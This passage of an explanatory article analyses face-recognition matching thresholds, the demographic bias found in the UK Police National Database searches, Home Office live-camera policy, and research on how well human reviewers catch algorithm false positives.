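The EU accepts five times as many false positives as NIST but far fewer misses, most likely because the settings differ. An impostor at a border has to turn up in person with someone else's passport, often within sight of a guard, whereas a fraudster online can try many stolen identities from anywhere. Misses also matter more at a busy crossing than on a phone, where someone who isn't recognised can type a PIN. For every million travellers using their own passports, a miss rate of 1% sends 10,000 to a border guard, and a rate of 5% would send 50,000.

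FIDO's limits also reflect what a laboratory can practically measure. BioLevels 1 and 2 require only 25 test subjects, who form 300 pairs. By the rule of three, 300 comparisons without a false positive show an FPR of at most 1 in 100, which is the limit for those levels. The 245 subjects required for BioLevels 1+ and 2+ form 29,890 pairs, almost exactly enough to show a rate of 1 in 10,000. A later passage in the requirements contradicts the table, giving 1 in 100 for Levels 1 and 1+ and 1 in 10,000 for Levels 2 and 2+. The table is more credible, because a test with 25 people could not support a limit of 1 in 10,000. Developers at BioLevels 1 and 2 must instead document the 1 in 10,000 rate with their own evidence.

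The figures in the table are not strictly comparable. FIDO's rates are for whole transactions, not single comparisons. FIDO also applies its limits to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, so a system's measured error rate has to be below the limit. The developer chooses the threshold, and FIDO requires the laboratory to use the same one for both error rates. Otherwise, a developer could pass the FPR test at a strict threshold and the miss-rate test at a lenient one.

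FIDO's FPR covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face. When attackers hold up a photograph or wear a mask, devices may accept up to 15% or 7% of attempts with each type of fake, depending on the level. An attacker with a good fake may therefore be hundreds of times more likely to be accepted than a random stranger, and a lower FPR would do little to reduce the attacker's chance.

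According to Marshalkin, NIST's guidelines also require that no demographic group's error rate be more than 25% worse than the rate for the whole population. False positive rates often differ between groups by far more than that. If the requirement covers false positives, many algorithms that easily meet the overall limit would fail it.

### Leads instead of decisions

A phone or a passport gate acts on a match automatically, but investigators searching for an unknown suspect usually want a list of people to look into. The software can produce that list without a threshold by ranking everybody in the database and returning the top few. Such a search always returns someone. If the suspect isn't enrolled, everyone on the list is the wrong person, so the FPIR is 100%.

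If an officer can dismiss a wrong candidate in a minute, while a missed suspect may mean an unsolved rape or murder, a lower threshold could easily be justified even if it finds only one more suspect for every 100 extra reviews. Images from security cameras are also often poor, so a threshold suited to passport photographs would discard many correct matches. The right person can still rank near the top of the candidate list when their score is low.

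A high FPR can do more harm than wasting a minute of a reviewer's time on each wrong candidate. The software picks out the most similar faces among thousands or millions, so the wrong candidates are the people a reviewer is most likely to confuse with the suspect. They may have to answer questions about a crime they had nothing to do with. A high FPR is defensible only to the extent that reviewers reliably reject wrong candidates.

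It also depends on the agency continuing to treat the result as a lead. Tech Policy Press' *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All in Danger* reports that Dermot Shea, former head of New York City's police, said a match is only a lead, not enough for an arrest. Miami's police have a similar rule. The article contrasts this with reports that US immigration officers may let a face-recognition app's result override proof of citizenship, even a birth certificate. A setting that suits a list of leads is dangerous when officers treat the top result as an identification, and the software doesn't prevent this.

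### The Police National Database

The UK's Police National Database is the best-documented case of police changing a search threshold and then changing it back. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month. The searches use Cognitec's FaceVACS software. The Home Office commissioned the test reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) and published the report that December.

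The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras and some police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. It made 3,513 searches for people who were enrolled and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.9, the TPR dropped to 91.9% and there were no false positives.

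The differences between groups depended on the threshold. With no threshold, almost every enrolled person came first, and every search returned candidates whatever the person's ethnicity. At 0.8, false positives were very unevenly distributed:

| Person searched for, not in the database | FPIR at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
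| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| Aged 12 to 20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30 to 41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the false positives disappeared, but the groups differed in their misses. The TPR was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. The results for Asian people fit a simple upward shift in scores, as in the two-group example. The results for Black people were worse on both false positives and misses, so the algorithm also separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs less well for them, at least on these photographs.

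A middling threshold can treat demographic groups less equally than a very low or very high one. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for unenrolled white men hardly ever returned anybody, while one in ten searches for unenrolled Black women did. The consequences fall on the people in the database whom the search wrongly lists, who tend to resemble the person in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the effect on them is larger when the operator applies a threshold to the candidate list.

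The direction of these differences is clear, but some of the ratios are imprecise. A rate of 0.04% would mean only one or two false positives even if all 3,914 searches had been for white people. Finding no false positives at a threshold of 0.9 is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, it implies an FPIR below about 0.08% if the searches were independent, but the 3,914 searches involved only 401 people.

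The test also used a much smaller database than the police do. If each comparison were independent, the 1.5% FPIR for men would grow to about 80% in a database of 19 million images. The real figure would differ, because the mix of people is different and false positives cluster in certain searches, but it would still be far above 1.5%.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports, from National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) documents, that police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. In September 2024 they learned from an earlier National Physical Laboratory review that wrong matches were more likely for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered the threshold raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change the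 following month after forces complained that the system was producing fewer leads.

The share of searches that returned potential matches had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender, but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

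The drop from 56% to 14% is not enough to determine how many correct results the police lost. Suppose the higher threshold performed as 0.9 did in the laboratory, with a TPR of about 92% and almost no false positives. Then only about 15% of searches were for people in the database, and nearly three-quarters of the searches that returned results at the lower threshold would have returned only wrong people. In that case, the police would have lost few real leads by raising the threshold.

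But the laboratory's images were mostly sharp and well lit, while security camera images are often blurry and poorly lit. If same-person scores are much lower in real searches, a large share of the lost results could have been correct. The two explanations support opposite policies, and to decide between them, the police would need to follow up a sample of searches and count how many results that appear only at the lower threshold lead to the right person. Complaints about fewer leads are not evidence for either explanation, because wrong candidates also look like leads until someone checks them.

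The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, over 99% of searches at the operational setting include the right person in the results if that person is in the database, but some groups are more likely to appear wrongly. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 gave a TPR of 91.9% and no false positives, so the operational threshold must be below 0.9.

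The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the data protection regulator learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, and calls this disappointing. By November 2025, the NPCC had received no reports from forces of wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. This is limited reassurance, since nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after a face search flagged him. The force later wrote to him that bias in the technology may have played a part.

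The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. If that holds on real images, forces would no longer have to choose between getting leads and treating groups equally, as they did in 2024. The Home Office also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, to examine the existing searches with help from the Forensic Science Regulator. It expected the inspection to start before the end of March 2026.

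### Live recognition in immigration enforcement

The Home Office made a stricter choice for live cameras, where an alert can lead to a stop within seconds. Its Immigration Enforcement arm borrows cameras and software from police forces to look for people on its own watchlists. *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* (February 2026) limits false alerts to 1 in 1,000 people who pass the camera and keeps the threshold at 0.64. It warns staff and suppliers against focusing so much on the recognition rate that false alerts become unmanageable.

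The policy relies on a separate test by the National Physical Laboratory, which used volunteers in real crowds in London and Cardiff. This test used different software from Cognitec's, so the thresholds are not comparable. At a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who passed by. It gave a false alert for 1 in 6,000 other people with a watchlist of 10,000, and for 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The formula N × FPR predicts this tenfold difference. At 0.64 there were no false alerts.

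The limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore hardly constrains the operator. Immigration Enforcement could lower the threshold from 0.64 to 0.60 and, with a watchlist of 10,000, still expect only a sixth of the false alerts its rules allow. The threshold of 0.64 is the real safeguard, but it also makes the system miss some targets. The policy's table doesn't show how many, because it gives a recognition rate only for 0.60.

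Early trials at the port of Holyhead, where ferries arrive from Dublin, were small. The first ran for three days without an alert. The second, in November 2025, scanned 5,474 faces and produced two alerts and one arrest, according to The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force*. Across both trials, the limit would have allowed seven false alerts.

On 8 October 2026 the Home Office published a new version of the policy, which covers civil as well as criminal immigration enforcement. The February version described watchlists of people with deportation orders or arrest warrants for immigration crimes. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that under the new rules each use needs a specific justification and a restricted watchlist, and officers may not take enforcement action on an automated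 alert alone. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch said identifying people suspected of civil breaches is different in kind from looking for criminals.

The cost rule gives some support to treating people who have overstayed a visa differently from violent offenders. Missing an overstayer probably does less harm, while a wrongful stop is just as unpleasant for the person stopped, and this favors a higher threshold. But a longer watchlist may also make targets more common, which favors a lower one. If targets became ten times as common and each miss mattered a tenth as much, the best point on a given ROC curve would not change.

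The cameras may soon scan many more people. In November, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office was considering them for transport hubs and public events. The government also plans a law on how police and other public bodies use face recognition, with an independent body that can enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

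Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, warned that some of the records behind the watchlists may be wrong, given past errors in digital visas. No threshold can solve this problem. If a record wrongly lists someone as having no right to be in the country, a camera that recognises them correctly will still cause a wrongful stop. The operator would count that alert as a true positive, and a more accurate algorithm would make the stop more likely.

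## Can human reviewers catch the false positives that remain?

People often propose making a loose threshold safe by having a person check each match before anyone acts on it. This works only if reviewers reject the false positives and keep the correct matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had scored. Untrained reviewers rejected most of the pairs that showed different people, but a smaller share of those that passed stricter thresholds. They also rejected a third of the correct matches.

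### An ROC curve from certainty ratings

People can rate how certain they are that two faces match, and these ratings can be used in place of similarity scores. Edakoth and colleagues used a seven-point scale from −3 ("I am absolutely certain these are different people") through 0 ("I am not sure") to +3 (absolute certainty that they are the same person). Each step between ratings can serve as a threshold. The strictest threshold counts only +3 as a match, the next counts +2 and +3, and so on, which gives six points on an ROC curve.

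Suppose a reviewer rates 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs, with these results:

| Lowest rating that counts as a match | TPR | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 30% | 3% | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| +2 | 52% | 9% | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| +1 | 67% | 17% | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 75% | 23% | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 85% | 36% | 1.39 | −0.34 |
| −2 | 94% | 56% | 1.40 | −0.85 |

The last two columns separate how well the reviewer distinguishes the pairs from how willing they are to declare a match. Sensitivity is

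d′ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

which estimates the distance between the two sets of impressions, in standard deviations, if both follow bell curves of equal width. Response bias, or the criterion, is

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(TPR) + Φ⁻¹(FPR)]

A positive c means the reviewer leans towards "different people", and a negative c means the opposite. In the table, c falls steadily while d′ stays close to 1.4, so all six points lie on nearly the same curve.

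If the two bell curves differ in width, d′ changes along the ROC curve. Edakoth and colleagues therefore also fit a straight line to the six points on normal deviate axes, like those of the original DET curve. The line's intercept and slope determine the area under the ROC curve (AUC), as they would for an algorithm with normally distributed scores. This reviewer's AUC is about 0.84.

Combining several people's ratings is harder, because they use the scale differently. *Comparing Human and Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, by Adler and Schuckers, found that some volunteers were almost never certain of a match, and some chose "not sure" where others would choose "probably different". The researchers put everyone's results on a common scale before averaging the curves. Experts differ too. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, by Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), found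 that trained examiners used the whole seven-point scale, while super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces) mostly gave highly confident answers. A rating of +3 may therefore be a stricter threshold for an examiner than for a super-recogniser.

### Testing reviewers on four algorithms' errors

Edakoth and colleagues ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave FPRs of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The algorithms were about equally accurate, and none missed more than 1% of same-person pairs at any of these thresholds.

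The four thresholds divide the highest different-person scores into three bands. The researchers took roughly the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, leaving out twins. They added the three same-person pairs that scored lowest above the strictest threshold. Each of 801 volunteers rated the twelve pairs for one algorithm, with no training and no time limit. Ratings of +1 or higher counted as a match.

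| Algorithm's FPR at the edges of the band | Different-person pairs that reviewers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The 10% is calculated from the published d′ and c. Reviewers accepted only 67% of the same-person pairs, even though every algorithm had scored them higher than any of the different-person pairs.

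Reviewers caught 91.5% of false positives in the loosest band and 79% in the strictest, so the share they missed more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%. Edakoth and colleagues mistakenly write at one point that detection fell by more than half.

I also doubt their suggestion that the change in c means reviewers were less inclined to answer "different people" in the strictest band. The pairs came in random order and reviewers didn't know which band each belonged to, so they could hardly have changed their standard for one band. The same-person pairs, and therefore the TPR, are identical in all three rows. When only the FPR rises, d′ falls and c falls by half as much, as happened here. The simpler explanation is that the faces in the strictest band looked more alike.

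The results also differed between algorithms. In the strictest band, the published values of d′ and c imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the pairs from algorithms A and D, 24% from B and 29% from C. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider both an algorithm's accuracy and how well people can catch its errors. The idea is sensible, but each of these percentages comes from three pairs of faces. With 200 reviewers per algorithm, the average for those three pairs is precise, but it doesn't show how well people would catch the algorithm's other errors. The study used 39 distinct pairs, of which only six showed the same person. The decline from the middle band to the strictest is better supported, because it appeared with all four algorithms.

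### What a reviewer does to both error rates

If the system accepts a match only when the algorithm and the reviewer both do, then

FPR after review = algorithm's FPR × share of its false positives that the reviewer accepts

TPR after review = algorithm's TPR × share of its correct matches that the reviewer accepts

When the algorithm runs at an FPR of 1 in 1,000, nine-tenths of its false positives fall in the loosest band, because only a tenth of them would reach the next threshold. Averaging the reviewers' results in this way, and treating the few pairs above the strictest threshold like those just below it, gives the following figures for an algorithm with a TPR of 99%:

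| Algorithm's FPR | False positives that reviewers accept | FPR after review | TPR after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.8% | 1 in 11,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.5% | 1 in 87,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 21% | 1 in 480,000 | 66% |

Using a threshold with an FPR of 1 in 1,000 and then a reviewer gives almost the same FPR as using the algorithm alone at 1 in 10,000. But the algorithm alone would keep 99% of correct matches, compared with 66% when the reviewer is added. For these algorithms and photographs, tightening the threshold tenfold would remove false positives while losing far fewer correct matches than adding an untrained reviewer.

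Stricter thresholds remove the pairs that look least alike, so each false positive that remains is harder for a reviewer to catch. Edakoth and colleagues warn that this increases the risk in settings such as law enforcement. But far fewer false positives remain. Among a million comparisons of different people, about 88 false positives would get past both the threshold and the reviewer at the loosest setting, and about two at the strictest.

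These figures are only illustrative. The researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band and the hardest correct matches, so people would probably do better on typical pairs. If reviewers accepted 95% of correct matches, the TPR after review would be 94%. But the photographs were sharp, frontal and evenly lit, unlike most street images. Nine of the twelve pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". The reviewers also didn't know what the algorithm had decided.

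### Seeing the algorithm's answer

In practice, reviewers usually know the algorithm's decision, because they are given pairs that it has declared a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of this knowledge by asking volunteers to rate twelve difficult pairs on the same seven-point scale. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. For each pair, the label was wrong for half of the volunteers who saw one.

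| Label shown | FPR | TPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The intervals for d′ overlap, but the intervals for c with the two labels do not. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how readily people declared a match but not how well they could tell the faces apart. Labels attributed to a person had the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement.

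If a "same person" label lowered c by the same 0.11 in the strictest band of Edakoth and colleagues' test, reviewers would accept about 24% of the false positives instead of 21%. That change is modest, but an algorithm that is nearly always right might sway people more than the labels in the experiment, which were wrong half the time.

Such an algorithm also makes false positives rare, and people tend to miss rare things. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people missed about a quarter of different-person pairs when such pairs made up 50% of the test, but nearly half when they made up 10%. In the Metropolitan Police's 2026 record, officers marked only one alert in 169 as false. These officers can also question the person, which a reviewer with two photographs cannot do.

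Mueller and colleagues gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed different people, and told them that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. It made no errors on these pairs, so the experiment could not test whether people catch an algorithm's false positives. Participants rated each pair alone, then again after one group saw the algorithm's similarity score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody reached the 100% they would have scored by copying the algorithm. Those who saw only the verdict leaned further towards "match". Those who saw the score changed their answers less when it was close to the threshold, which seems a good reason to show it.

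In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave participants advice from a simulated face-recognition algorithm that made some errors. Even when the algorithm was wrong only on pairs that more than 89% of people judged correctly, participants often failed to correct it, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. They did better with the algorithm's help than alone, but consistently worse than the algorithm by itself. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people's use of such advice came closest to the least efficient of the models it compared.

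Conditions at a busy checkpoint may strengthen the algorithm's influence on reviewers. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm influenced people more when the faces were masked. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people relied on the algorithm more when they were hurried. An agency could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's, and could mix known different-person pairs into their work. The known pairs would show how many false positives reviewers catch, and might keep them alert.

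### Do trained examiners do better?

The best-known comparison of experts and algorithms, *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested 184 people on the same 20 difficult pairs of face images. Forensic examiners, who prepare evidence for courts, and facial reviewers, who are trained to make quicker comparisons, had three months and could use their own tools. Students completed the test in one session.

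| Group | People | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Four algorithms from 2015 to 2017 had AUCs of 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96. In two years, algorithms went from matching the median student to outperforming the median examiner. Among the people tested, every specialist group included someone who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score.

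Examiners rarely made confident mistakes. They gave the highest "same person" rating to 0.9% of different-person pairs, or about four of their 456 judgements. That is encouraging for court evidence, but the test didn't use a modern algorithm's errors. The researchers selected the pairs partly because algorithms from 2006 had performed poorly on them.

Later work confirms that specialists have an advantage. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reported accuracies of 97% for seven super-recognisers, 90% for examiners and 82% for students on a difficult test of face pairs. On a test modelled on checking the candidates that a search returns, the figures were 76%, 69% and 46%, so even the super-recognisers were wrong on about a quarter of the candidate lists. In both tests, the difference between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to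 chance.

Many people who check faces at work are not experts in this sense. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better on average than untrained people, although German passport officers did better in another study. Neither experience nor a job title guarantees accuracy, so an agency that relies on human review needs to test its own staff.

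### Why studies of people report the AUC

An algorithm can compare billions of pairs, but an examiner may spend days on one. In 2018, Phillips and colleagues tested examiners on 20 pairs because that was how many examiners were willing to compare over three months. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) also used 20 pairs to test 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on masked faces.

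The 2018 test had only eight different-person pairs, so one person's measured FPR could only be a multiple of 12.5%. The AUC is a finer measure with so few answers, because it compares each of the 12 same-person pairs with each of the eight different-person pairs, and each of these 96 comparisons changes the AUC by only about 0.01.

But a person with an AUC of 1 on this test could still have a high FPR. If the pairs are independent, making no errors on eight different-person pairs shows only that the person's FPR on similar pairs is below 31%, with 95% confidence. Someone who wrongly accepts one pair in ten and someone who wrongly accepts one in a thousand could both get a perfect AUC.

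*A Covariate-Adjusted Homogeneity Test with Application to Facial Recognition Accuracy Assessment* (Nguyen, Phillips and Tang, 2023) reanalysed the 2018 ratings by fitting an ROC curve for each group. Examiners had a significantly higher AUC than facial reviewers, but the two curves differed significantly only at FPRs between 0.15 and 0.8, far above those at which most systems run. With eight different-person pairs, the test could easily have missed a difference at lower FPRs.

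The same limit affects the evidence for a better way to combine people with algorithms than giving a reviewer a veto. In the 2018 study, averaging one examiner's ratings with the rescaled scores of the best algorithm gave a median AUC of 1, better than averaging two examiners. NIST noted that forensic laboratories did not combine them like this in real cases. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) examined when averaging helps, using 73 people, 84 pairs and an algorithm with an AUC of 0.947. Averaging generally helped if the person's AUC was no more than 0.092 below the algorithm's. Including people further behind mostly made the result worse than the algorithm's alone.

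An agency could use this result to decide whose ratings to include, but the cut-off of 0.092 comes from one algorithm and one set of pairs. With 42 different-person pairs, the lowest nonzero FPR the test can measure is 2.4%, so it's unknown whether averaging also helps at the thresholds operators use.

Reviewers see only the pairs that the algorithm has accepted, so measuring how well they catch false positives doesn't require each of them to judge millions of pairs. If they wrongly accept about 10% of the false positives, then by the rule of 30 the test needs about 300 different ones, which a large group could share. Finding that many is harder. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, it takes 30 million comparisons and therefore photographs of at least 7,747 people, nearly four times as many as Edakoth and colleagues had.
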